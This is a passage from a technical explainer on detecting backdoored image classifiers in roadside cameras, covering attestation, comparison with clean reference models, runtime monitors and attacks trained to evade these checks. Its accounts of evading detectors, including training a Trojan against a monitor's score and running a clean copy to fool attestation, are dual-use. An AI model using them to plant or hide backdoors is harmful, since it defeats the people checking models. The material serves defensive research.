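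Both kinds of check have trouble with an attacker who keeps a clean copy of the model on the device. In TrustSeed, such an attacker could look for the weights the TEE has just changed, make the same changes to the clean copy and run that instead. Alsharkawy and colleagues reply that this would take long enough for the verifier to notice the delay. But a single inference reads almost every weight once, and comparing two versions of a model needs only a few such passes, so the extra delay could be shorter than the normal variation on a mobile connection. Timing the inference inside the TEE would be more reliable than timing the reply at the server.

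An attacker who controls the operating system could have the Trojan classify the camera's frames while keeping the clean copy elsewhere in memory and directing every check to it. Even a full hash would then match. To rule this out, the TEE has to control which memory the classifier reads, or run the classifier itself.

Running large models entirely in a TEE used to be impractical. *DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Intel's SGX, which then offered 128 MB of protected memory, while the image classifier ResNet-101 needed 189 MB for its weights. A 20 MB model would have fit, though a cheap camera chip may offer much less protected memory than an Intel processor. If the classifier has to run outside the TEE, checking the kernel as well as the model makes this kind of substitution harder.

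### Four other ways to check a model

DeepAttest hides a device-specific fingerprint in a model's weights. Before releasing a model, the device's maker adjusts selected weights to encode a secret string of bits, with little effect on accuracy. The TEE later extracts the string and lets the model run only if every bit is correct. The main purpose is commercial, to stop customers from running unauthorised models on the maker's hardware. Defences in this field often have commercial aims. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis et al., 2026) reviewed 71 papers and found that half of the proposed defences deal with intellectual property, compared with about a quarter of the attacks.

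DeepAttest should stop someone who replaces the whole model, since the new one would lack the fingerprint. Chen and colleagues also list fault injection, which changes parts of the memory, among the attacks it addresses. Alsharkawy and colleagues disagree, because only some of the weights carry the fingerprint and an attacker can change the rest. Their objection seems right for a Trojan that changes only a few weights.

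NeuNAC, from 2021, uses a fragile watermark, a hidden pattern that breaks when someone modifies the model. According to Alsharkawy and colleagues, it can reveal any fine-tuning and detects both Trojans and flipped bits. Embedding the watermark slightly reduces accuracy, which is acceptable for classifiers but not for models that generate text. NeuNAC would suit a truck classifier, but the maker would have to embed a new watermark every month and then test the watermarked model, because the cameras will run that version.

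Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, hash only the layers where a flipped bit would do the most damage. The hash is just 8 bits long. It starts with a secret table $T$ that contains the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order, and processes the weights $x_1, x_2, \dots$ one byte at a time:

$$h_j=T\big[h_{j-1}\oplus x_j\big]$$

where $\oplus$ combines two bytes bit by bit. Every number appears in the table exactly once, so changing a single byte always changes the final hash. If an attacker changes two or more, the effects cancel out by chance in 1 case out of 256. The owner also keeps the order of the weights secret, so that an attacker cannot calculate which changes would cancel.

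On an embedded Jetson TX2 board, HASHTAG detected all the attacks on six image classifiers, with no false alarms, by hashing between one and five layers of each. For MobileNetV2, it hashed five of the 53 layers, which took about 0.1 milliseconds, compared with 182 milliseconds for the classification on the graphics processor. But the attack in these tests flipped bits to ruin the model's overall accuracy. An attacker planting a Trojan wants to preserve accuracy and can change layers that HASHTAG doesn't hash. Javaheripi and Koushanfar argue that their method applies to any change in the weights, but it can detect changes only in the layers it hashes. Hashing five layers takes so little time that a camera could probably hash all 53.

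*AID* (2021) checks a model by running test inputs close to the boundary between two classes, where a slight change in the weights is likely to change the predicted class. The check itself needs no access to the weights. *AID* detected eight kinds of tampering, including Trojans, with at most four such inputs and no false alarms. *VerIDeep* (2018) used a similar idea and reported a detection rate above 99.5% with fewer than ten inputs, even when the model returned only its top label.

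These inputs are images, so AID suits a camera classifier well. Alsharkawy and colleagues point out that the inputs are fixed, so an attacker who obtains them can store the correct answers. The maker could use each input only once, but an hourly check with four inputs would use 2,880 per camera in a month. Even then, an attacker with a clean copy of the model could run it to get the correct answers. Inputs so close to a boundary could also cause false alarms in a fleet with several kinds of processor, for the same reason that Möller and colleagues' attack works.

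| Method | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepAttest | A fingerprint in selected weights | An attacker can change the other weights |
| NeuNAC | A watermark that breaks when the model changes | It costs some accuracy and suits only classifiers |
| HASHTAG | Short hashes of the most sensitive layers | A Trojan can be confined to other layers |
| AID | The predicted class of a few test inputs | An attacker can learn the inputs |
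| TrustSeed | A hash of the last activations and outputs | It missed about 30% of random single-bit flips |

Some of the triggers described earlier would evade all of these methods. A fault attack like LATCH disturbs one calculation without changing the weights, and HAMLOCK's hidden circuit changes the answer after the model has finished. Attestation could catch the second stage of a dormant Trojan if someone alters the weights in memory, since that changes the model after approval. With only one to five weights altered, a full hash would be the safest choice.

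### Why control-flow attestation misses changed weights

Other methods measure what a program does while it runs. Control-flow attestation records the path a program takes through its code, such as which way it goes at each branch and where it returns after each function. It is designed to detect attacks that exploit a memory bug to make a program execute its existing instructions in an order its developers never intended. These attacks don't change the program's file, so an ordinary hash of the file would not detect them.

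SeCA checks a program's control flow on a Raspberry Pi. Extra instructions in the program send selected branches and jumps to the trusted execution environment (TEE), which checks whether the path is valid. Wang and colleagues then combine the results from many devices, such as a swarm of drones, into one report. They assume that physically tampering with a device requires taking it offline for a while, so each device's TEE also keeps a running count of heartbeats.

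A Trojan model doesn't change the path the program takes to compute $W_i\,a_{i-1}+b_i$, because the program runs the same loops and multiplications whatever numbers $W_i$ contains. The application may branch differently on the result, for example by recording a truck or not, but both branches are legitimate parts of the program. Alsharkawy and colleagues therefore consider control-flow attestation ineffective against both Trojans and flipped bits.

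It is still useful on a camera, because an attacker who hijacks the application could discard the model's answer and report an empty road. Measuring the weights would not reveal this.

### Attestation in current guidance

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security now treats attestation as a normal part of running edge models. Its guidance, which took effect on 15 July 2026, recommends verifying a model's signature before loading it and continuing to check its integrity afterwards. It advises security teams to collect model hashes and attestation results from their devices, and recommends that even small organisations set an alert for unexpected hash changes.

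Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (September 2026) goes further and makes access depend on the attestation result. A verifier releases model weights, keys or data to a device only after the device has shown that it is in an approved state. Access works like a renewable lease that expires when fresh evidence no longer matches that state. The road authority could send the July model encrypted and give each camera a key that is valid for one day. A camera that failed attestation would lose access to the model within a day, provided it also erased the decrypted copy from memory.

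A healthy camera that lost its connection would also stop working when its lease expired. Microsoft recommends that devices working offline keep verifying and enforcing the rules locally, and postpone risky operations if their hardware cannot provide acceptable evidence. For a roadside camera, the authority would have to choose between a longer lease, which also gives an attacker more time, and a camera that stops working during a network failure.

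The guidance also recommends that changes made on site appear as deviations from the approved measurement instead of becoming the new standard unnoticed. This suits cameras that receive every model from the maker. If each camera fine-tuned its own model, the 10,000 cameras would soon have different weights, and the verifier would have no hash to compare them with.

Microsoft distinguishes attestation, which establishes whether the platform is trustworthy, from provenance, which establishes whether the model is. Provenance is evidence of where a component came from and how it was built. Because "a clean runtime can still execute a poisoned artifact," as Microsoft puts it, the verifier should require both attestation and provenance.

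### When the golden reference is the Trojan

A verifier can only compare a camera's model with the one that the maker approved. If $\theta_{\text{camera}}$ and $\theta_{\text{approved}}$ are the two sets of weights and $\mu$ is any of the measurements described above, attestation tests whether

$$\mu(\theta_{\text{camera}})=\mu(\theta_{\text{approved}})$$

Suppose again that an attacker altered the June model before the maker signed it. The maker then computes the golden hash from the Trojan model, and every camera that installed the update correctly reports the same hash, so every check passes no matter how often the verifier repeats it.

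Running the model also fails to reveal a Trojan that was already there when attestation was set up. With TrustSeed, the verifier's golden copy would be the Trojan model, so the verifier and the device would get the same activations. AID would derive its test inputs from the Trojan model, and DeepAttest would embed a valid fingerprint in it. Alsharkawy and colleagues report that TrustSeed detects Trojans, but they mean Trojans planted after the verifier had obtained a clean copy.

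In this situation, attestation can flag the wrong device. If one of the 10,000 cameras had missed the June update and was still running the clean May model, it would be the only one to fail attestation.

Provenance evidence may reveal some kinds of tampering that happened before the model was signed. The authority could also compare the June model with an earlier model that it has reason to trust. It would have to compare how the two models behave, because their hashes would differ even if the update were legitimate.

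## Comparing a new model with trusted reference models

Before the rollout, the road authority could check whether the June model differs from the May model in ways that retraining without a trojan would not produce. This requires retraining models several times without a trojan to measure how much they normally change, but it doesn't require knowing or guessing the trigger.

Comparing a new model with a single trusted model isn't enough to detect a Trojan, because ordinary retraining also changes the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranked every word fragment in a small language model's vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning had changed the weights that respond to it. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what might have looked like tampering was an ordinary effect of fine-tuning. Khilar therefore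 compared each suspect model with several clean fine-tunes. A piece of the real trigger phrase then ranked first for all 14 ordinary Trojans on two language models.

### Measuring an honest update

*Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) applies the same idea to image classifiers that their makers fine-tune repeatedly. Its method, MIST, uses pre-activations, the values $W_i\,a_{i-1}+b_i$ that a layer computes before applying the non-linear function $\phi$. Individual neurons can have very different values in two clean training runs, but the distribution of values in a layer is more stable.

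The maker first builds a record of honest updates:

1. Split the trusted training images into two equal halves. Train a model from scratch on one half, then fine-tune it on the other. The result is a pair of models, one from before an honest update and one from after it.
2. Run both models on the same clean test images. For each class, take the images that the model assigns to that class and collect their pre-activations in the last convolutional layer, near the end of the network.
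3. Scale these values to lie between −1 and 1, sort them into bins and divide by the total, which gives a histogram for each class.
4. Compute the distance between the two models' histograms for each class $c$:

$$x_c=\big\lVert S_c^{\text{after}}-S_c^{\text{before}}\big\rVert_2$$

5. Repeat all this with different random splits. Pasini and colleagues used 15 pairs.

The 15 sets of distances have a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, which describes how much each class's distance varies and which classes vary together. When a real update arrives, the maker measures its distances $x$ from the previous version in the same way and computes the squared Mahalanobis distance:

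$$D^2=(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

If the classes vary independently, $D^2$ is the sum of each class's squared deviation from its average, measured in standard deviations. A camera with four classes would have a threshold of about 18.5. An update in which all four distances were two standard deviations above average would score 16 and pass. An update in which the "empty road" distance was five standard deviations from its average and the other three were at theirs would score 25 and raise an alarm. The covariance matters when classes normally change together. If the distances for cars and trucks usually rise and fall together, a large change for trucks alone is more suspicious than the same change for both.

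The threshold is meant to let 99.9% of honest updates pass, assuming their distances follow a normal distribution. Fifteen pairs are not much data for setting such a threshold. One of the test datasets has 43 classes, and 15 observations can't determine how 43 quantities vary together, so the researchers use a standard correction that pulls the estimate towards a simpler form. The real false-alarm rate could be well above 0.1%.

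### How many Trojans it caught

Pasini and colleagues tested MIST on ResNet-18 classifiers with eight kinds of Trojan and four sets of images: everyday objects (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN), traffic signs (GTSRB) and faces (CelebA). For each set, they trained ten clean models and ten models with each kind of Trojan. In a second experiment, they added one clean fine-tuning step before the update under test and kept the old record of clean updates.

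| Images | Trojans caught, one update | Clean models flagged | Trojans caught, extra step | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 77 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 76 of 80 | 1 of 10 |
| House numbers | 72 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 77 of 80 | 2 of 10 |
| Traffic signs | 80 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 10 |
| Faces | 57 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 64 of 80 | 1 of 10 |
| All | 286 of 320 (89%) | 0 of 40 | 297 of 320 (93%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |

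The paper reports an average accuracy of 0.95 after one update and 0.89 with the extra step. Both figures give clean models and Trojans equal weight, so they don't show that the type of error changed. After one update, every error was a missed Trojan. With the extra step, MIST caught slightly more Trojans but flagged about one clean model in seven.

Neural Cleanse, ABS and FeatureRE, which all try to reconstruct the trigger, had average accuracies of 0.64, 0.73 and 0.75 on the same models after one update. The comparison somewhat favours MIST because the other three have no clean earlier version of the model to compare with.

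Pasini and colleagues call their second experiment "multi-step", but a camera with monthly updates goes through twelve steps a year. They leave long series of updates as an open question and suggest rebuilding the record of honest updates when new clean data become available. Rebuilding it takes 30 training runs, which is feasible for a small camera model.

### References trained from scratch

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, a University of Szeged study, describes a method that, unlike MIST, does not need a trusted earlier version of the model. In its scenario, a consumer protection authority secretly orders a model from a company that trains models for customers. The authority supplies the images and knows the training recipe, so it can train its own reference models and check whether the company's model resembles them.

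The Trojans in this study are semantic backdoors triggered by an ordinary kind of picture. In one example, the attacker labels pictures of fruit and vegetables as horses. The model still recognises real horses, and tests of its normal task would not include pictures of fruit or vegetables.

The authority trains 14 clean models with different random seeds and 14 Trojans with various semantic backdoors. To compare two models, it runs both on the same images. For each image it measures the angle between their two lists of class scores, as one minus its cosine, and it takes the standard deviation of these values over all the images as the distance $d$. A suspect model's score is its median distance to the clean references $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_{14}$:

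$$s(\theta)=\operatorname{median}_i\; d(\theta,\theta_i)$$

With a median, one odd reference model has little influence. The 14 Trojans serve only to set the threshold between clean and suspicious scores. The authority chooses the threshold that gives the highest value of Youden's J on its own models:

$$J=\text{share of Trojans caught}+\text{share of clean models passed}-1$$

Guessing gives a J of about 0, and a perfect check gives 1. A check that flags every model catches every Trojan but passes no clean model, so it also scores 0. When there are as many Trojans as clean models, accuracy is $(J+1)/2$.

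The researchers tested each of the 28 models against the other 27, both for CIFAR-10 and for Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, with ordinary and adversarial training. Adversarial training uses images slightly altered to mislead the model, here by up to 4 or 8 brightness levels per pixel. The table compares the distance method, measured on ordinary test images, with K-Arm, which searches for small triggers much as Neural Cleanse does, and with SCALE-UP, the brightening test described earlier.

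| Images and training | Distance to clean models | K-Arm | SCALE-UP, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (4 levels) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (8 levels) | 1.00 | −0.07 | 0.21 |
| Imagenette, ordinary | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Imagenette, adversarial (4 levels) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Imagenette, adversarial (8 levels) | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

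K-Arm's failure is expected because a semantic backdoor has no small trigger to find. SCALE-UP normally tests single images, so it had to be adapted to test whole models, and it was given no images containing the trigger. Neither method is a very strong baseline here.

A J of 1.00 means that the method classified all 28 models correctly. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval extends down to 0.80, or 90% accuracy. The true figure may be even lower, because the researchers tried 100 combinations of image set, distance and averaging method and chose the best one using some of the same models that appear in the table.

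The method did less well on some other images. For dog breeds, J was 0.43 with ordinary test images and 0.79 with adversarially altered ones. For a set of 100 faces, it ranged from −0.43 to 0.71, depending on the images used for comparison. Reese and colleagues report a similar problem with a detector that subtracts a reference model's weights from the suspect model's. Its AUROC was 96% in one TrojAI round on object detection and 52%, barely better than guessing, in another. A camera maker would therefore have to test any such method on its own models and footage first.

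### One Trojan in a thousand updates

Suppose one update in 1,000 is a Trojan, and a check is right 95% of the time on both Trojans and clean models. If it raises an alarm, the chance that the update really is a Trojan is

$$P(\text{Trojan}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.95\times 0.001}{0.95\times 0.001+0.05\times 0.999}\approx 1.9\%$$

If one in 1,000 updates contained a Trojan, the check would catch 95 of the 100 Trojans in 100,000 updates and raise 4,995 false alarms. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented. Nobody has publicly reported a Trojan model in an OTA update, so the real share may be far lower, and an even smaller proportion of alarms would then be correct.

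The share of alarms that are real depends mainly on the false-alarm rate, which the experiments can't measure precisely. If MIST flags 0.1% of clean updates, the rate its threshold is set to give, about 47% of its alarms would be real. But a method that flags 7% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in a test of 40 clean models, and only about 1.3% of its alarms would be real. At the 15% false-alarm rate that Pasini and colleagues measured after an extra update, the share would fall to 0.6%.

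How much false alarms matter depends on how many updates a company screens. At a 5% false alarm rate, a company that screens 1,000 updates a day would get about 50 false alarms a day, and its staff would soon stop taking them seriously. A camera maker with one update a month would get a false alarm about every 20 months. It could hold back that update for a week and investigate, even though the alarm is almost certainly false.

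### A second check and a human reviewer

If a second check is also right 95% of the time and its errors are independent of the first's, requiring both checks to flag a model raises the share of alarms that are real to about 27%, but together they catch only 90% of the Trojans. Independence is a strong assumption, though. If the second check also flags half of the clean models that the first wrongly flagged, the share rises only to about 3.5%.

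Detectors tend to agree. In the first nine TrojAI rounds, the average correlation between two detectors' outputs was between 0.68 and 0.87, according to Reese and colleagues. Some of this agreement is on the right answer, which is harmless. However, combinations of detectors often did worse than the best single detector on models not used for tuning, and Reese and colleagues give shared errors as a possible reason. Combining detectors from several research teams worked better than combining detectors from one team.

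It therefore makes sense to choose a second check that works differently from the first. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared the weights, internal activations and outputs of Trojan language models with those of the models they came from. Training the Trojan to behave like the original on inputs without the trigger badly weakened the comparisons of activations and outputs but hardly affected the best comparison of weights. Reordering the neurons inside a layer, which leaves the model's answers unchanged, had the opposite effect. No method withstood both evasions, and nothing obvious stops an attacker from combining them, although a defender could try to put the neurons back in order.

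If a released model fails the check, a human reviewer could repeat the training on a separate computer, with the same frames and starting weights, and run the check on the result. If the repeated model passes, someone may have altered the released model's weights or the training program. If it also fails, the cause is probably in the frames, the labels or the starting weights, and the reviewer can look at the frames on which the old and new models disagree. The cause may be a few thousand mislabelled trucks or a harmless change, such as the first snow of the year.

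In some cases, the reviewer will not be able to tell whether a fault was planted. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" Trojans, which are shortcuts that clean models learn from their data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut without having planted it, so the reviewer should probably reject the model whether or not anyone intended the fault.

### When the reference is wrong

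Both methods rely on a clean reference model. If the May model already contains a Trojan that survives fine-tuning, the change from May to June may look normal, and MIST may not raise an alarm. It might well raise one later, when the maker replaces the Trojaned model with a clean one, because that change is unusual.

Training references from scratch avoids this problem only if the data and the recipe are clean. If the recipe begins with another company's pretrained model, every reference has the same starting weights. Any Trojan in those weights could survive in all 14 "clean" models, and the suspect model would match them closely.

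An attacker could also spread the change over several months and keep each step below the threshold. The maker could guard against this by also comparing each new model with a fixed version from a year ago. But legitimate changes would accumulate over that year too, and MIST's false alarms rose after just one extra step.

Pasini and colleagues assume that new images come from the same distribution as the old ones. Camera makers retrain largely because the distribution has changed, so the first winter update could look like an attack. A maker with two years of trusted footage could build some of its reference pairs by training a model on autumn footage and fine-tuning it on winter footage, so that its record of legitimate updates includes a change of season. This seems sensible, but I know of no test of it.

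Differences in training settings can also cause false alarms. When Khilar's suspect and reference models were trained with different settings, the method flagged two of six clean models. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size, the method flagged no clean models and still detected every Trojan. The Szeged researchers warn that their method could flag a company that merely saved money by training for less time than agreed. They don't see this as a serious fault, because the customer would want to know about the shorter training too.

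The road authority usually has neither the maker's training data nor its training method. It could demand both in the contract and pay another company to train the reference models, at about a hundred times the cost of training a single model. The mystery-shopping approach would be a poor substitute, because it tests a company on a model that nobody will use. A company would pass if it planted a Trojan only in the cameras' model, or if it recognised the test order.

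For models that locate objects, *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes using statistics from the training data as the reference instead of a second model. A detector makes many overlapping predictions and then discards most of them. The method counts how often each class appears before that filtering, on a small set of clean images, and compares the counts with the training statistics. This still requires trusting the training data, and ordinary imbalances between classes can also shift the counts.

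### Attackers who train against the check

An attacker who knows how the comparison works can try to make the Trojan pass it. The Szeged researchers did this to their own method. They first trained a clean model $\theta^{c}$ and then, starting from its weights, trained a Trojan $\theta$ with the loss

$$\gamma\,L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+(1-\gamma)\,d\big(f_\theta(x),f_{\theta^{c}}(x)\big)$$

The first term trains the model on its normal task and the backdoor. The second applies only to clean images and penalises any difference from the clean model's scores, which is what the authority measures. A smaller $\gamma$ hides the Trojan better but makes it less likely to work.

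The researchers then tested the method on 25 clean models and 25 Trojans, 15 of which came from this attack. With ordinary test images, J was 0.39 when the authority had 28 reference models and 0.48 when it had 180, which corresponds to 37 of the 50 models classified correctly. The attack thus made the simplest form of the method much less useful.

Using different images partly restored detection performance. The authority can use the suspect model to generate images that the model confidently assigns to a class but that differ from the real training images of that class. For a Trojan model that mistook fruit for horses, this produced fruit-like images that the model labelled as horses. Clean models respond differently to such images, so the distance between the suspect model and the references grows. J rose to 0.68 with 28 reference models and 0.72 with 180. K-Arm scored 0.00 on the same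 models.

Other attacks of this kind have fewer drawbacks for the attacker. Khilar added the detector's score to the training loss as a penalty, and the method no longer recovered the trigger at any penalty strength. The Trojans still worked every time, and clean accuracy stayed the same. *Game of Trojans* (2024) reports that Trojans trained to evade detectors that examine a model's outputs did so in most settings. Pasini and colleagues did not test MIST in this way. An attacker could presumably add a penalty for changes in the histograms, and I see no reason why that would be harder than what Khilar did.

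However, these attackers all control the training process. Someone who can only mislabel frames in the maker's storage can't add a term to the loss, so the ordinary test results are a better guide to that case. The check is weakest against an insider or an intruder in the training system. People outside the training team should therefore run it on separate computers, with test frames the training team has never seen.

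Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that no efficient test can tell certain Trojan image classifiers from clean reference versions, even with access to all the weights. The proof relies on a standard assumption about a hard mathematical problem. Unlike the earlier result of Goldwasser and colleagues, it covers common pretrained networks. But the clean versions in the proof are copies of the original model with random noise added to some of the weights. Honest retraining doesn't normally add such noise, so a maker with the original might notice something odd without being able to show that it was a Trojan. The attack also lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and an ordinary acceptance test would catch a drop at the upper end of that range.

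### Small edits, converted models and weather

The MIST experiments tested eight kinds of Trojan, all planted through training. The AI agents described earlier instead edit a small number of weights directly, and Dabholkar and colleagues found that they often confined their edits to neurons that were nearly inactive on clean images. MIST records a layer's values only on clean images. It takes them before the non-linear function, so it includes values from inactive neurons, but a few neurons make little difference to a histogram of the whole layer. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 has 512 channels, so completely changing one would move at most about 0.2% of the histogram, which honest retraining could easily hide. GPT-6 Astra has planted a working Trojan in a ResNet-18 by editing weights, so researchers could already test MIST on such a model, but I have found no sign that anyone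 has.

Comparing outputs may be no better, because a model with such an edit gives almost the same scores as the original on every image without the trigger. The Szeged attack needed training to achieve this. The generated images might still expose the edit if the search happens to reach the inactive neurons.

Neither study tested models in the compressed form that a camera runs. Reese and colleagues warn that pruning and quantization can change weights in ways that look like a Trojan or hide one. The maker should at least convert every reference model with the same converter as the update and compare the converted files. Otherwise the check might mistake the effects of conversion for a Trojan, or miss a Trojan that becomes active only after conversion. Output comparison is easier to adapt than MIST because it needs only the class scores, while MIST needs the values inside a layer, which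 many camera chips don't give access to.

Nobody seems to have tested either method on triggers such as rain, fog, heat or a date. The nearest evidence comes from two of the triggers in the MIST study. One, a faint wave pattern across the entire image, was the hardest to detect. MIST caught 30 of the 40 Trojans that used it, while Neural Cleanse caught 13 and also flagged 12 of the 40 clean models. The other trigger imitates reflections on glass, and MIST caught 36 of 40. These results suggest that a trigger doesn't have to be small for MIST to work, which is an advantage over detectors that search for patches. But fog varies much more than a fixed wave, and it is hard to predict how that would affect the histograms.

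The Szeged results are harder to apply to weather triggers such as fog, because the Szeged triggers were pictures unrelated to the model's task, whereas a foggy road is part of a roadside camera's normal task. Many of the Szeged Trojans also assigned other unfamiliar pictures to the attacker's class, which may have made these Trojans easier to recognise.

The road authority can also test the June model by running it and the May model on the same foggy frames and counting how often they disagree. If the May model detects trucks where the June model detects no vehicles, someone should look at those frames, but the rest don't need labels. The comparison works for any condition in the authority's archive, provided the May model doesn't have the same Trojan. The authority would have to continue the comparison on the cameras after the update to cover kinds of fog that no camera has yet recorded.

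## Watching model behaviour after deployment

The cameras will eventually film weather that no test set contained. If a Trojan in the June model becomes active then, the road authority can still discover it through continuous behavioural verification, a repeated check of how the model behaves. For every frame, the camera records the model's label, its confidence and a few numbers that summarise the activations inside the network. Software compares these records with a reference profile of how a trusted model behaves in the same conditions, and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. A person or an automatic rule then responds.

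Recording eight 16-bit numbers per frame takes only 1.4 MB of storage per camera per day, while 4K video could take about 600 GB. But this kind of monitoring can detect a Trojan only after it has acted at least once, so the truck the attacker cared about may have passed before anyone responds.

### Activations outside the usual range

In many networks, a neuron outputs zero unless its input is positive, so each frame switches some neurons on and leaves the others off. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, used this as the basis of a monitor. For each class $c$, they stored the set $Z_c$ of on/off patterns that correctly classified training images produced in a layer near the output. If the network assigns a new image to class $c$ and the image produces the pattern $q(x)$, the monitor raises a warning when

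$$\min_{z\in Z_c}\mathcal{H}\big(q(x),z\big)>\gamma$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ counts the neurons whose state differs and $\gamma$ is the number of differences allowed. The table shows the results for a digit classifier that misread 1.19% of its test images. The last column follows from the other figures.

| Differences allowed | Images flagged | Flagged images that were wrong | Share of all errors caught |
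|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

A stricter monitor catches more errors but raises far more false alarms. The trade-off was worse for stop signs, where the strictest setting flagged 32.92% of the images.

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, used neurons' actual values instead of their on/off states. For each class, their monitor stores the lowest and highest value of each neuron. These ranges form a "box", and the monitor rejects any image with a value outside it. A class can have several boxes if its images fall into distinct groups. Checking an image took less than a millisecond on a laptop, even with several layers monitored. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a more tolerant version that raises an alarm only if too many neurons are outside their bounds.

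By design, a box monitor never rejects an image that was used to build it. This is a problem if the maker builds the boxes from poisoned training data. Images of trucks with the trigger are labelled "empty road" in that data, and the Trojan model gives them the same label, so their activations become part of the normal range for an empty road. The maker should build the boxes from trusted images that the trainers never used.

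With a clean profile, such a monitor would probably detect a Trojan with dedicated trigger neurons, like the one in *BadNets*. It may do worse with natural triggers, such as the sunglasses and bandanas in the Chicago study, which seemed to activate the same neurons as ordinary pictures.

### A monitor in hardware

Sateesan and Dushku (2026), in *TERMon*, built a monitor for edge devices that checks only eight numbers per image. Two describe the input's average brightness and contrast, three summarise activations inside the network, and three describe how confident the output is. If the model assigns an image to class $c$, the image passes only if

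$$\ell_{c,j}\le x_j\le h_{c,j}\qquad\text{for every } j=1,\dots,8$$

where $x_j$ is the $j$-th number and the limits $\ell_{c,j}$ and $h_{c,j}$ come from clean images of that class. The researchers set the limits so that about 1% of clean images would fall outside at least one of them, and measured 1.03% on 8,000 test images. On a small programmable chip, the decision took two clock cycles.

They then flipped random bits in the model's weights. In eight of the 18 altered models, accuracy barely changed, and the monitor flagged about 1% of images, as it did for the intact model. The other ten lost 49.6 to 73.7 percentage points of accuracy, and the monitor flagged between 66.5% and 100% of their images. Sateesan and Dushku consider this proportionality an advantage, because a satellite operator doesn't want to reload a model over a harmless bit flip. But it also means the monitor would not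 reveal a Trojan before the trigger appeared. They did not test any Trojans, so it is unknown whether the monitor would reveal one after that.

The tests with simulated bad weather used an intact model. The monitor flagged 76.2% of images with severely reduced contrast, 15.3% of those with severe fog and 4.1% of those with snow. Severe fog alone raised the alarm rate about fifteenfold.

### A monitor tested on Trojan models

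Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, did test their monitor on Trojans. It works on vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and use several "attention heads" to decide which patches matter. On a clean image, the heads concentrate on different places. A conspicuous trigger patch attracts nearly all of them, while a faint pattern across the whole image affects some heads much more than others. Let $a^{(i,h)}$ be the share of attention that head $h$ in layer $i$ gives to each patch. The monitor computes two scores:

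$$S_{\text{cons}}=\max_i\ \operatorname{mean}_{h<h'}\cos\big(a^{(i,h)},a^{(i,h')}\big),\qquad S_{\text{var}}=\max_i\ \operatorname{Var}_h\big[H\big(a^{(i,h)}\big)\big]$$

The first score is high when the attention heads all attend to the same place. The second is high when the heads differ greatly in how widely they spread their attention, as measured by the entropy $H$. An image is suspicious if either score is more than three standard deviations above its average on 128 clean images.

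| Trojan | Trigger | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | Patch | 100% | 1.58% |
| TrojViT | Patches | 90.80% | 5.94% |
| BadCLIP | Patch | 100% | 0.17% |
| BadVision | Faint pattern over the whole image | 96% | 3.00% |

These results are much better than SCALE-UP's on the same models, and the scores use attention values that the network computes anyway. But the false-alarm rate depends heavily on the 128 reference images. In theory, each threshold should flag about 0.15% of clean images. For BadCLIP, the actual rate was 0.17% with nature photographs as the reference images and 8.52% with food photographs.

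Huang and colleagues also let the attacker train against the monitor. When they penalised the second score while training BadVision, the monitor caught none of the triggered images and the model's normal performance hardly changed. The attack still succeeded 35% of the time, which could be often enough to be useful to a smuggler. Their conclusion that nobody can suppress the two signals without destroying the attack therefore seems too strong.

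According to the DetectViT paper, the method cannot stop Trojans triggered by a natural feature of the scene, such as fog or rain, and existing test-time detectors share this weakness.

### Confidence scores and drift tests

Monitors that need only the model's output are easier to install. The simplest out-of-distribution score is the highest probability that the model assigns to any class:

$$s(x)=\max_i\,p_i(x)$$

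A low score suggests that the image is unlike the training data. In tests of this method, Henzinger and colleagues had to set the threshold at 0.9 or even 0.99, because networks often give near-certain answers for images of things absent from their training data. A Trojan probably makes the score even less useful. The attacker's training rewards high confidence in the false label, so a triggered frame may look more normal than a foggy frame that a clean model classifies with low confidence.

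Summary statistics can hide how poorly such scores work at a low false-alarm rate. Sateesan and Dushku measured how well the entropy of a model's output distinguished house numbers from the everyday objects the model was trained to recognise. Entropy had an AUROC of 84%, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% it detected only 2.8% of the house numbers.

Drift tests compare many frames at once. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest gap between two distributions:

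$$D=\max_v\big|F_{\text{today}}(v)-F_{\text{reference}}(v)\big|$$

where $F(v)$ is the share of frames with a confidence of at most $v$. If a trigger affects $m$ of the day's $n$ frames, it can change $D$ by at most $m/n$. Three hours of fog could change it by 12.5%, which is easy to detect. A truck that is in view for ten seconds could change it by only 0.012%. With 86,400 independent frames, chance alone often produces a gap of 0.3%, so no drift test on a whole day's output would reveal the truck. It would, however, report plenty of harmless changes, such as a cloudy day.

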